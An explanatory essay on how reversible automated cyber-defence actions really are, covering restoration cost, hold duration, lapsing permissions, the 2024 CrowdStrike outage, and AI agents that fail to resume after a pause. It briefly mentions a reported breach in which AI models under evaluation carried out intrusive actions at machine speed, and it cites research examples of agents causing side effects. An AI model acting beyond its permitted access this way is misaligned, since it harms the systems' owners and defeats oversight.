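# When a reversible pause becomes irreversible: restoration cost, time limits and cumulative damage

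## What makes a defensive action reversible?

An automatic cyber defence is software that watches a computer network for signs of attack and responds on its own, for example by cutting an infected machine off from the rest. Most large organisations automated detection and many responses years ago, but left human analysts to judge which alerts were real. Attackers now often move too fast for analysts to do this in time. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to a second machine, and that the fastest on record took 27 seconds. Intruders can also be AI models, as in the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, which the paper cites. In that breach, models under evaluation carried out thousands of actions at machine speed.

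An automated defence that responds without waiting for a person will sometimes act on a false alarm. One popular answer is to let it act alone only where someone can undo the action afterwards, for example by releasing an isolated computer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists reversibility among the conditions that justify more autonomy, along with a decision window too short for competent human review and a delay that would help the adversary. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the American and Australian cyber agencies want organisations that deploy AI agents to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency, and to keep people in charge of irreversible actions.

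Microsoft already sells a feature that implements this proposal. Automatic attack disruption cuts off devices and disables user accounts without asking first, and Microsoft tells customers that their security team can undo every automatic action. Microsoft reports that in one incident at the direct-selling company QNET, the software isolated a compromised device 128 seconds after the first alert.

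Estimates of how often such a system hits the wrong target differ. Microsoft claims a precision of at least 99% for its containment actions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation in which a language model judged alerts and isolated whatever it called malicious with a confidence of 0.8 or more. The median time to contain an attack was 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a human reviewed every alert, but automation contained fewer attacks (17 against 32), partly because the model dismissed some real ones. Of 16 automatic actions a day, two hit harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an incident, and raising the threshold to 0.95 still left 1.3 wrongful actions a day. The case for automating only reversible actions depends on those wrongful actions doing very little harm.

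### Throttling, isolation and suspension

Throttling limits how fast a system may work or communicate, without stopping it. Isolation cuts a system's connections to other systems while it keeps running. Microsoft's version blocks nearly all of a device's network traffic but leaves open the channel to the security services that monitor it. The system described in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which learns defence policies, isolates a machine by changing the rule that sets which other machines may communicate with it, so that neither users nor other parts of the network can reach it. Suspension stops a system's execution and keeps its state, so that it can resume where it left off. A reboot is none of these, because it erases what was in memory; in *FOE-Dreamer* it also ends the sessions of everyone logged in. A hold is any one period of throttling, isolation or suspension, from start to release.

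Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent on one of its servers to process orders. At 02:00 on a Saturday, the retailer's automatic defence receives an alert about that server and isolates it. The alert may be false.

An operator can easily lift a pause, for example by selecting the device in Microsoft's console and picking ["release from containment"]. But this does not undo the effects of the pause. Orders that came in overnight are late, a permission that the agent had to renew every few hours has lapsed, and some customers have bought elsewhere and may not come back.

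*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for governing automatic defences, works through a similar case. A defence agent detects files being renamed in bulk on an important application server, takes this for ransomware, isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service account. The renaming was an approved data migration, and the quarantine disrupts a service that customers use. In the illustrative audit that follows, the action passes on recovery because a rehearsed rollback exists, even though the service was interrupted. The audit faults the action on other grounds, because the agent's declared operating limits did not mention the migration.

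### Restoration and compensation

Strict restoration brings back the state that existed before the action while preserving the legitimate work others have done since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint of 17 November on the actions of AI agents, sets three conditions for it. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full earlier state. The actor must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

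The order server's network settings meet the first condition if the defence logged the rule it changed, and the server's memory is intact because the server never stopped running. The second condition is less certain. If only the security team can release the server, the software that isolated it lacks the authority to restore it, and the team may be asleep at 02:00 on a Saturday. Microsoft partly addresses this by making isolation expire after a set time, which it describes as a guard against prolonged business impact. The third condition fails as soon as one customer finds the shop unresponsive and orders from a competitor, because restoring the server does not recover that order.

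The proviso about later work is easy to break. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. In all four variants of the test, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work, while a merge that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. A firm that reloads its server from a 02:00 snapshot after a false alarm runs the same risk, because an isolated server keeps running and may hold new records that exist nowhere else.

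When the earlier state can't be restored, it may be enough to compensate with a further action, such as a refund, that reaches an acceptable substitute. The idea comes from databases. A database usually locks the records that a transaction touches until the transaction ends, so one that takes hours or days keeps others waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, called a saga. Each short transaction releases its records as soon as it finishes, and the sequence is paired with compensating transactions C1, C2 and so on. If the saga breaks off after some step Tj, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, from Cj back to C1.

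A compensating transaction undoes an earlier transaction "from a semantic point of view" but need not return the database to its earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, it cancels a seat by subtracting one from the number of reservations rather than restoring the old number, because other passengers may have booked in the meantime. If a letter has already been posted, the compensation is a second letter explaining the mistake. If a cheque has been printed, it is an order to the bank to stop payment. Garcia-Molina and Salem concede that firing a missile may have no compensation. Sagas were designed to avoid holding locks for too long, and they give up exact restoration to do so.

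Two recent schemes turn these ideas into classes that someone can assign to an action in advance. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, who trace theirs back to the saga, have four:

- An idempotent action leaves the outside world unchanged, like reading a file.
- A reversible action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing one and then the other amounts to doing nothing. Creating a file and deleting it is their example.
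- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays the fee.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

"Idempotent" is an odd label for the first of these. In mathematics, an idempotent operation has the same effect done twice as done once. Isolating a server meets that definition, but that doesn't make it harmless.

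Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, R0 to R4, and attach a default rule about autonomy to each.

| Class | Way back | Default rule for the machine | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Act alone | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | Reversible |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Compensable |
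| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Compensable or irreversible, depending on cost |
| R4, irreversible | None | Never act alone | Irreversible |

In both schemes, the lower boundary depends on cost. One uses a bounded cost to separate R2 from R3, and the other uses a prohibitive cost to separate compensable actions from irreversible ones, but neither definition includes a figure.

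Papers disagree about how reversible isolating a machine is. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to availability in R3, so a defence following their defaults would have to wake someone before isolating the order server. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a security system that may run only reversible tactics unattended. They count quarantining a mailbox as reversible and disconnecting a machine as irreversible, even though the system must write a reversal script for every action it proposes. Their stated worry is that isolated servers can take engineers hours to restore. *SecODD*, by contrast, gives quarantining a single machine as its standard example of a reversible action, with a rollback time of minutes. The command is much the same in each case, but the papers differ in how much of the aftermath they count.

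Some designers prefer a score to a class. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives each type of repair a reversibility *r* between 0 and 1, fitted to 30 recoveries that people had labelled by hand. Rolling back a configuration gets 0.90, rate limiting (a form of throttling) 0.45 and a restart 0.10. The formula then brings in *B*, the action's blast radius, which is roughly how much of the system it may disturb:

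confidence in rollback = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. The system acts by itself when an action scores 0.6 or above. Rate limiting scores 0.45 and goes to a human if its blast radius equals *B*max, but it scores 0.725 and runs unattended if its blast radius is half that. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rates a sequence of undo steps by its weakest step and gives zero to any action with an external side effect, which is close to a numerical version of Waghmare and Sufi's third condition.

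### Lost time

Neither set of classes accounts well for time. In Zhai and colleagues' definition, the inverse *a*⁻¹ immediately follows the action *a*, but a hold lasts for hours before it is lifted. Suppose *U* is what the rest of the world does in those hours, with the symbols read from right to left. The definition requires that *a*⁻¹ ∘ *a* leave everything unchanged. The firm cares whether *a*⁻¹ ∘ *U* ∘ *a* has the same result as *U* alone, that is, whether Saturday ends as it would have ended without the alarm. The results may be the same for a server that nobody would have used that night, but for a server that takes orders, they differ as soon as it misses one.

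Restoration can return the server to its state at 02:00, but it cannot recover the time lost since then. Working through the backlog at double speed is compensation rather than restoration, because the orders still go out late.

Zhai and colleagues explicitly treat the clock time an agent has used as a sunk cost, with no bearing on how far to roll back. That is sensible for their problem, in which a user changes her mind halfway through an agent's task and the time already used is lost whichever step the agent returns to. When a defence acts, however, most of the time is still ahead. Each further hour of isolation is a loss it could avoid by releasing the server, so the decision should take the length of the hold into account.

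Boboila and colleagues distinguish temporary actions, such as isolating a machine or blocking network logins, from permanent ones, such as revoking a credential or deleting an account. Defenders must eventually lift a temporary action because the loss of service grows while it lasts, but lifting it too soon lets an attacker back in with a stolen password. Microsoft gives its customers the same warning. The hardest case in *BlueSTAR* is the main administrator account of a Windows network. Its password is stored in service settings, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network, and no one can reliably list them all, so no automatic system can safely reset it. The only response left is containment, which has to last as long as the threat does. The defender cannot observe when the threat ends, because a stolen password remains usable after every visible trace of the theft is gone.

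### Reversible for whom?

Waghmare and Sufi judge every action from the position of a "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools are being assessed. In their class R2, the principal accepts the substitute. Zhai and colleagues count an outcome as acceptable if it fits the user's revised instructions. Waghmare and Sufi consider outsiders only as a reason why restoration fails, since it requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Neither group asks whether outsiders accept a substitute such as a refund.

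Whether isolating the order server is reversible depends on whose position is considered. For the company that runs the defence, it is reversible, because one command ends the isolation. For the firm that owns the server, it is compensable at best, through refunds, apologies and overtime. For a customer who needed a spare part by Saturday evening, it is irreversible. Kang, Yun and Choi note that harm from automatic defence spreads across many providers and their clients, unlike the harm from a car crash, which occurs at one physical point. An outside security provider may therefore record a successful reversal even though its client lost money that night. A rule that lets a machine act alone because its actions are reversible needs to specify whose position is used to judge reversibility. Using the defender's position permits the most automation but leaves out most of the damage.

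The command that reconnects the server works as well on Monday as it did a minute after the alarm, but it can stop restoring anything in four ways. Restoring the server and its records may cost more than the firm can reasonably pay. The hold may outlast a time limit, after which restoration becomes impossible or much more expensive, as when the agent's permission lapses. A dependent process, meaning a machine, program, firm or person that needs the server's output to keep working, may fail while it waits. Or the defence may impose many short holds, each harmless alone, until the accumulated harm is too great for any single release to undo.

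## What does it cost to restore a paused system?

An undo command is of little use if putting things right afterwards costs more than the firm can pay. A defence therefore needs to measure how far it has moved the order server from its earlier state and how much it would cost to restore that state. Researchers in AI planning, which studies how a machine can find a series of actions that leads to a goal, have developed ways to calculate both, and they treat reversibility as a matter of degree.

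### Counting the steps back

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted AI agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They needed a score for how hard it is to get from the present state, *x*, back to an earlier one, *y*. They called it reachability:

R(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ]

Here *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, E is the expected value (the average over chance outcomes), and "max" means that the agent follows the highest-scoring plan for returning. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, lowers the score with each extra step. If γ is 0.99, a return that takes exactly ten steps scores 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.90, and one that takes exactly 300 steps scores about 0.05. The score is 1 if the agent is already in state *y* and 0 if there is no way back.

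As γ approaches 1, the number of steps matters less, and R becomes the probability of ever getting back. A server that is certain to work again in a year then scores 1, the same as one that is certain to work again in a minute. This is the ordinary yes-or-no idea of reversibility, and it leaves out most of what the firm cares about.

A lower γ takes delay into account but mixes it with risk. With γ at 0.99, a certain return in ten steps scores 0.90, the same as a single step that restores the server 91 times in 100 and otherwise breaks it permanently. The score also depends on what counts as a step, so anyone using the formula has to choose γ with the step length in mind. For a certain return, a score of 0.05 means a delay of five hours if each step takes a minute, or twelve and a half days if each takes an hour.

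Another problem with using 1 − R as a penalty for damage is that it reaches its maximum as soon as an agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases carries the same penalty as breaking one. For the order server, the penalty would reach its maximum at the first lost order and would not increase if the server then stayed isolated until Monday.

Krakovna and her co-authors therefore proposed relative reachability, which takes all possible states into account instead of a single earlier one. For each state *s*, it measures how much harder *s* is to reach from the present state *x* than from a baseline state *b*. The penalty is the average of these losses, with gains counted as zero:

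penalty = average over all *s* of max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*x*; *s*), 0)

Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, because more states become unreachable. In one of the paper's test environments, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box to the side, where it can still move the box, or take a shorter route that pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. The simple penalty is the same for both routes, because neither lets the agent return to its exact starting position. Relative reachability gives the corner route a higher penalty. But these environments are grids with a handful of squares. Nobody could list all the states of a retailer and its customers, so the formula is more useful as a definition than as something a defence could compute.

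The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In another of the grids, it can take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt puts it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. A defence scored against this second baseline would continue to be penalised for every file it had saved from ransomware.

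Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the present with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action, and by running both worlds forward to catch delayed effects. For the order server, this means comparing Saturday with and without the isolation. The forward run matters here because some of the harm, such as a lapsed permission, appears only hours after the defence acts.

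### Putting a price on the way back

A step that takes one keystroke and a step that takes a technician's afternoon count the same in *N*. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give each action its own cost instead. They work at JPMorgan's AI research group and have in mind agents that use software tools on someone's behalf. In their model, an action can have several outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurred but can't choose it. They define two budgets for undoing an action:

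- The weak budget assumes good luck during recovery. For each outcome of the action, it takes the cheapest route back that could work, and the budget is the largest of these costs.
- The strong budget assumes bad luck. It requires a recovery plan that gets back whatever happens, and the budget is the most that the best such plan could cost.

An action is weakly or strongly *k*-bounded reversible if its weak or strong budget, respectively, is at most *k*. A strong budget of 50 is always enough for recovery, while a weak budget of 50 may or may not be enough.

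The paper's example is an agent that shops online. It can search for an item, add it to the cart, remove it, place the order, cancel an order that has not shipped, or return one that has. The example assigns a cost of 10 to returning an item and 1 to every other action. Adding an item may fail because the shop may sell out before the agent finishes.

If "add to cart" puts the item in the cart, the agent can undo it by removing the item. If the item has sold out, the agent can search again. Either action returns the agent to where it was at a restoration cost of 1, so the strong budget is 1.

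Undoing "place order" means getting back to a full cart with no order placed. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it again, at a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the return alone costs 10 and the total is 12, so the weak budget is 12. The strong budget has no upper limit because the last step, "add to cart", can fail any number of times. Each failure sends the agent back to searching, and each new attempt costs another 2.

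Canonaco and colleagues still count such an action as reversible in the older, yes-or-no sense. Planning theory usually assumes "fairness", which means that every possible outcome of an action eventually occurs if an agent keeps repeating it. Under this assumption, the agent will eventually get the item into the cart, but there is no limit on how many attempts this takes, so a guaranteed return can have an unlimited cost. They prove that the worst-case cost is finite only if the recovery plan contains no such loop of repeated attempts.

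An unlimited worst case is often less alarming than it sounds, because the model contains no probabilities and treats a step that fails once in a million tries the same as one that fails half the time. Suppose that adding the item works half the time. After a return, the agent then needs two attempts on average, and the expected cost of undoing the order is 10 + 2 × 2 = 14. The chance that the cost exceeds 30 is about one in a thousand. If a firm can estimate how often its recovery steps fail, it would do better to budget for a rare bad case than to rule out every plan with a loop. Without such an estimate, it has good reason to treat the missing limit as a warning.

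Recovery is impossible if the action destroys the information needed for it. Suppose two servers have different firewall rules, and a defence overwrites both with the same new rule without recording the old ones. No single recovery procedure can then return both servers to their earlier states. Canonaco and colleagues show that additional resources do not help in such a case, so the defence has to log the old rules before acting.

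They also tried to calculate budgets for 1,871 actions from standard planning puzzles. They found a finite strong budget for 383 actions, proved 158 irreversible and could not classify 813. For another 506, the recovery plan they found was certain to work eventually but had no cost limit. This doesn't show that unlimited recovery costs are common, because 504 of the 506 actions come from a single puzzle. The search also considered only a restricted set of recovery plans, so some of the 506 may have a plan with a limit.

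Switching from a flat cost of 1 per action to costs that rise with the number of things an action changes raised the average weak budget from 4.5 to 17.2, but no action changed class. A label such as "reversible" is therefore a poor guide to what recovery will cost.

### Adding the length of the hold

Like Zhai and colleagues' definition of an inverse, both measures start from the state immediately after the action and leave out the hours that a hold lasts. Here is a cost function for the order server that includes them, with invented figures. The firm loses $1,000 for every hour that the server is isolated, which is the holding cost. Restoration costs $500 if the defence releases the server within 8 hours. After that it costs $6,000, and after 7 days it costs $60,000. The jumps stand for deadlines, such as the moment when the agent's permission lapses and someone has to set it up again.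 For a hold of *t* hours, the total is:

C(*t*) = 1,000*t* + restoration cost at *t*

| Length of hold | Holding cost | Restoration cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $4,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| 8 hours | $8,000 | $500 | $8,500 |
| 9 hours | $9,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| 14 hours | $14,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| 7 days | $168,000 | $6,000 | $174,000 |
| 8 days | $192,000 | $60,000 | $252,000 |

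If the firm is willing to lose up to $20,000, the hold that began at 02:00 on Saturday reaches that limit after 14 hours, at 16:00 the same day. After that, undoing the isolation would cost more than the firm is willing to lose.

If the firm instead counts only restoration cost, which stays at $6,000 until the end of the seventh day, a $20,000 budget would allow the hold to last all week. By then the firm would have lost $168,000 in business. A security provider that pays for the repair but not the lost orders has an incentive to count this way.

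Most extra hours cost $1,000, but the ninth costs $6,500 because it also takes the hold past the first jump in cost. An average cost per hour would not show this difference. The hourly loss is the same at 09:30 and at noon on Saturday, but a person reviewing the alert at 09:30 has a much stronger reason to decide within half an hour.

In Canonaco and colleagues' terms, "isolate the server for at most four hours" has a strong budget of $4,500, provided the release always works. "Isolate the server until someone releases it" has no finite budget, because nothing limits *t*. These are different actions, even though the defence starts both with the same command. An automatic expiry, like the one Microsoft offers, turns an open-ended isolation into a time-limited one.

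These figures are simpler than a real firm's would be. Holding cost is rarely constant, since a shop loses less at 03:00 than at noon. Restoration cost is also hard to predict. The largest recent test of it began with an error in a security product.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update to gather data on new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. Falcon read past the end of the data, which crashed Windows.

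CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online after that were safe. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

This was not a hold, because nobody had chosen to pause these computers, but it shows that reversing a command and restoring the machines can take different amounts of work. CrowdStrike reversed the command quickly and from one place. That did not help computers that crashed every time they started, because they could not stay running long enough to receive the correction.

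Someone had to go to each affected computer to repair it. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff did this at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. A technician started the computer in Safe Mode, a minimal version of Windows, entered a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, deleted the faulty file and restarted the machine. Some computers needed a different operating system loaded from a USB stick. If that failed too, staff reimaged the computer, replacing the contents of its disk with a standard copy. This restores a working computer, but not files stored only on that disk.

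ECU Health has about 14,500 devices and recorded 8,647 crashes that day. Most of the machines recovered after a restart once the corrected file was available, but 729 needed repair by hand. The group recovered most devices within 24 hours and closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the first reports. Staff first reported crashes at 01:30, but nobody told the executive on call until 03:40, and the central command centre didn't open until 05:30. A firm whose order server goes down at 02:00 on a Saturday could easily wait as long before anyone begins to restore it.

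The servers that delivered the hospitals' medical records software were much easier to restore. They load a standard image at every start and discard any changes made since the last one. Restarting them was enough because they held no data that needed to be kept, but the servers that kept their own data needed the manual procedure.

Recovery times varied widely across the country. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks, so they could measure the outage as it happened. Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed with these scans, 58.1% were back within 6 hours and 7.8% were down for more than 48 hours. They write that the repair required direct access to every affected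 computer, but ECU Health's experience suggests that this is too strong, since a restart fixed most of its machines. The scans covered only systems connected to the public internet, and a hospital's website may recover long before the computers on its wards.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, three days after the crash. By the afternoon of 24 July, the number of Windows machines online with its software was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the crash, and by 29 July it was about 99%. This number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was more or less complete by 29 July. The 97% figure overstates the share of crashed machines that had been repaired, because it also counts machines that never crashed. Even so, reaching 97% took more than a hundred times as long as withdrawing the update.

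The delay was long partly because so many machines failed at once. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, its chief executive said in an interview reported in OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). If each reset took ten minutes, an invented figure, the work would take about 6,700 hours, or nearly three days for a hundred technicians working without a break. The last server would be down for nearly three days, though its own reset took only ten minutes. If a defence quarantines thousands of machines on the same false alarm and people have to release them one by one, the rollback time of a single machine is likewise a poor guide to the total.

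Repairs were probably the smaller part of Delta's costs. Fortune (2024) reports that the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights and expected to lose $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation, and to spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews. These sums grew with every flight Delta cancelled while its systems were down, so most of the $550 million total is holding cost. The total comes to $13,750 per server.

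A defence that isolates a machine can keep its own channel to that machine open, as Microsoft's does, so that an operator can release a thousand devices from one console. A technician has to go to every machine if the hold cuts that channel too, as happened after the CrowdStrike crash.

### AI agents that lose their place

Most of ECU Health's workstations worked normally after a restart. An AI agent restarted halfway through a job may not recover as fully, because much of what it needs to continue is in the record of what it has done so far.

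Firms often run agents in containers, which package a program with the files it needs so that a platform such as Docker or Kubernetes can start, stop and replace it automatically. These platforms treat containers as disposable, but the frameworks developers use to build agents depend on conversations and unfinished work still being there later. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines what happens when agents built with these frameworks run in containers.

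Restarting a container clears the program's memory but keeps the container's files. Replacing the container, which happens with every software update, also discards those files, so only data stored outside the container survives. Suspending the program keeps its memory, but a defence that stops the container instead of freezing it will cause a restart when it releases the agent. And if an agent stays frozen for days, a routine update may replace its container.

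Mastouri and her co-authors compared the documentation of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, with that of the container platforms. They used a language model to find places where the two conflict, checked its 45 suggestions by hand, and derived 14 "operational contracts". Each is a guarantee that a deployment must provide for the agent to survive some ordinary event. Four concern saved data, eight work in progress, and two users and outside resources. They then examined the code of 433 agent systems on GitHub and found that at least one contract applied to 75.5% of them.

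| What should happen | Systems assessed | Systems that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversations, paused runs and memories survive a restart | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| The same data survives replacement of the container | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| A run waiting for a person's answer survives a restart | 56 | 23 (41.1%) |
| An interrupted background run can resume | 61 | 54 with no means of doing so (88.5%) |
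| Outside resources, such as rented computers, stop after the agent is killed | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| The agent has time to finish its current work before a stop | 8 | 8 (100%) |

Of the 99 systems that lose data in a restart, 77 have no permanent storage. The other 22 have a database, but they never save the agent's data to it. Saving the data is not enough to resume background work. Of the 54 systems that can't resume it, 28 keep their data through a restart. The saved data includes how far the job got, but nothing in the code starts the job again.

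The last row comes from a mismatch between two default settings. LangGraph's production server allows running work 180 seconds to finish after a request to stop, but Docker kills the program after 10 seconds. All eight systems the researchers could check had kept Docker's default. A defence that stops such an agent "gracefully" will therefore usually cut it off before its work is finished.

Reading code can mislead, so Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems and restarted, replaced and killed containers while agents were working. To check whether a conversation had survived, they asked about something said earlier and recorded whether the relevant messages still reached the language model. Of the 16 failures they had predicted from the code, 14 occurred. The other two were predicted for the same system, whose prebuilt software contained safeguards that its public code did not show.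 Of eight cases in which they expected no failure, seven passed and one was inconclusive.

The individual results show that small differences can determine whether an agent recovers. Two systems kept every conversation through a restart but lost all of them when their containers were replaced. A third saved its progress correctly, but after a kill its job stayed marked "in progress" forever. A fourth picked up its interrupted job within 30 seconds.

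The researchers also found 122 cases in which developers had repaired such problems. In 78% of them, the developers changed only the agent's own code, and only two thirds of the repairs fully solved the problem. A security team can decide how to stop an agent and for how long, but it usually depends on the developers to have already made the agent able to resume.

The study covers only one framework and public Python projects with at least ten "stars" from other users. Many of these may be demonstrations that nobody relies on, and a bank's private agents may be more robust. The 12 systems in the live tests can't be used to estimate how common failures are, because the researchers picked them to cover as many contracts as possible. However, the researchers counted a contract as broken only if they could prove it from the code, so the true failure rates among the projects studied may be higher.

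*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) covers more frameworks and tests their own resume functions. For five of them, Khan wrote short programs that don't use a language model. Each step in these programs has an effect that should happen only once, such as a payment, and a ledger outside the framework records every effect. Khan interrupted or killed each program, resumed it and counted the ledger entries.

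After a crash, the LangGraph framework reran a finished step even though it had saved the step's result. It did not rerun finished steps after a planned interruption, such as a wait for someone's approval. CrewAI's documentation says completed work will not run again, but in practice it did. In one test, the framework's own data showed the correct total afterwards, and the duplicate appeared only in an outside ledger. If the step had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice and the firm's records would have looked correct. A third framework, pydantic-graph, would not load its own saved file after a crash in the middle of a step. This prevents duplicate payments, but the job can't continue.

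When Khan killed a program while it was waiting for a person, the three frameworks tested for this restored it correctly and the payment went through only once. Mastouri and colleagues, however, found that 41.1% of systems lose a run in that situation. The results probably differ because the frameworks can save a waiting run, but many developers never connect them to permanent storage.

Releasing a paused agent twice can duplicate a payment. Khan had several processes answer the same waiting approval at once in LangGraph, and nearly all of them triggered the payment. With 16 processes, one approval led to 16 payments in all ten tests. LangGraph does not record the approval as used until the next step has finished, so any answer that arrives before then triggers another payment. The same could happen if two members of a security team both resume the order agent on Saturday morning. Khan built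 a fix in which the first process claims the approval in a shared database and the others receive an error.

Khan doesn't estimate how often these failures occur in practice, but the tests suggest that the difficulty of restoring an agent depends on when it is paused. An agent stopped while waiting between steps is easy to restore, but one killed in the middle of a step may repeat it or never resume. A defence could make restoration easier by letting the current step finish first, but if the alarm is real, that step may be part of the attack.

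Restoring an agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, does not cancel requests it has sent since the checkpoint was saved. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored agent has no memory of the approval or the payment, so it may ask for approval again or buy a second laptop.

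They propose that the system running the agent should keep its own record of every approval and payment, and that the agent should not be able to change this record. The record must also show which requests refer to the same purchase. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a restored request to "approve the purchase" repeats the old one or is new. Their software checks each restoration against the record and rejects the restoration if there is no safe way to continue. They have used a computer to prove that the software's core is correct, but have tried the software only in small tests.

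The order agent could have the same problem. Suppose it had just asked the bank to charge a customer when the defence cut its connection at 02:00. The bank takes the money, but its reply never arrives. When the defence releases the server, the agent may send the request again. A common precaution is to attach a unique number to each payment request so that the bank can ignore a repeat. Mastouri and colleagues found five repairs that add this kind of protection.

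The $500 restoration cost for a short hold applies only if the agent has such protection and resumes where it stopped. Otherwise, staff have to compare the firm's orders with the bank's records, refund the duplicates and restart the stalled jobs. The bill could exceed $500 even if the hold lasted only a minute.

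## When does a pause last too long to undo?

Even an agent that resumes exactly where it stopped may find that its surroundings have changed. During a pause, other systems keep deleting old messages, cancelling permissions that nobody has renewed and reassigning unfinished work. Each of these routines can limit how long a pause can last and still be undone. Makers of common software publish many of these limits, which range from a few hours to half a year.

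### Permissions that lapse

Many computer systems grant access only for a limited time. A lease is a permission or claim that lapses unless its holder renews it in time. A certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity to other machines, has an expiry date, after which those machines normally refuse to connect. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen credential, but a paused system can also lose access it was entitled to, because an isolated server cannot reach the machine that issues renewals and a suspended program cannot request one.

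How long a hold can safely last depends on how much time the permission has left when the hold begins. Suppose the order agent's permission lasts 12 hours and the agent renews it every four. A hold can therefore begin with between eight and 12 hours left. If the defence isolates the server at 02:00 on Saturday, just before a renewal is due, the permission lapses at 10:00. In general, a permission that lasts *L* hours and is renewed every *r* hours is only guaranteed to have *L* − *r* hours left when a hold begins. If a designer sees "12 hours" in the settings and allows 11-hour holds, a hold can end as much as three hours after the permission lapses.

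When a permission lapses, the delay depends on who can issue a new one. If the agent can get one by itself after release, the delay may be a few seconds. If a manager had to approve the original, the agent has to wait for that manager, who may not be at work until Monday.

### Missed messages and missed deletions

Apache Kafka is software that passes messages between programs. The retailer's website might add each order to a Kafka log, which the order agent reads in sequence, saving its place as it goes. Kafka deletes messages after seven days by default, so if the agent is cut off for eight days, it may never see the first day's orders. An operator can also cap the size of the log, and how long the agent can be paused without missing orders then depends on traffic. A log capped at 100 gigabytes holds 20 hours of messages if they arrive at 5 gigabytes an hour, but only ten hours if a sale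 doubles the traffic.

Kafka also deletes the bookmark after a time limit, which before version 2.0 was 24 hours by default, even though messages lasted a week. Apache Kafka's *KIP 186 Increase offsets retention default to 7 days*, the proposal that changed this, explains that a program offline for more than a day either processed the whole log again or skipped some messages, depending on a setting. Programs that ran only on business days lost their place every weekend. The order agent could ship orders twice if it processed the log again, or never ship the orders it skipped. According to the proposal, keeping bookmarks for a week would take more storage and memory, which was one reason for the old limit.

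Restoration can have a deadline too. Some Kafka logs keep only the latest value of each item, and their deletion markers last one day by default. A program that rebuilds its records by reading such a log from the beginning must finish within that time, or it may miss some deletions and keep records that should be gone.

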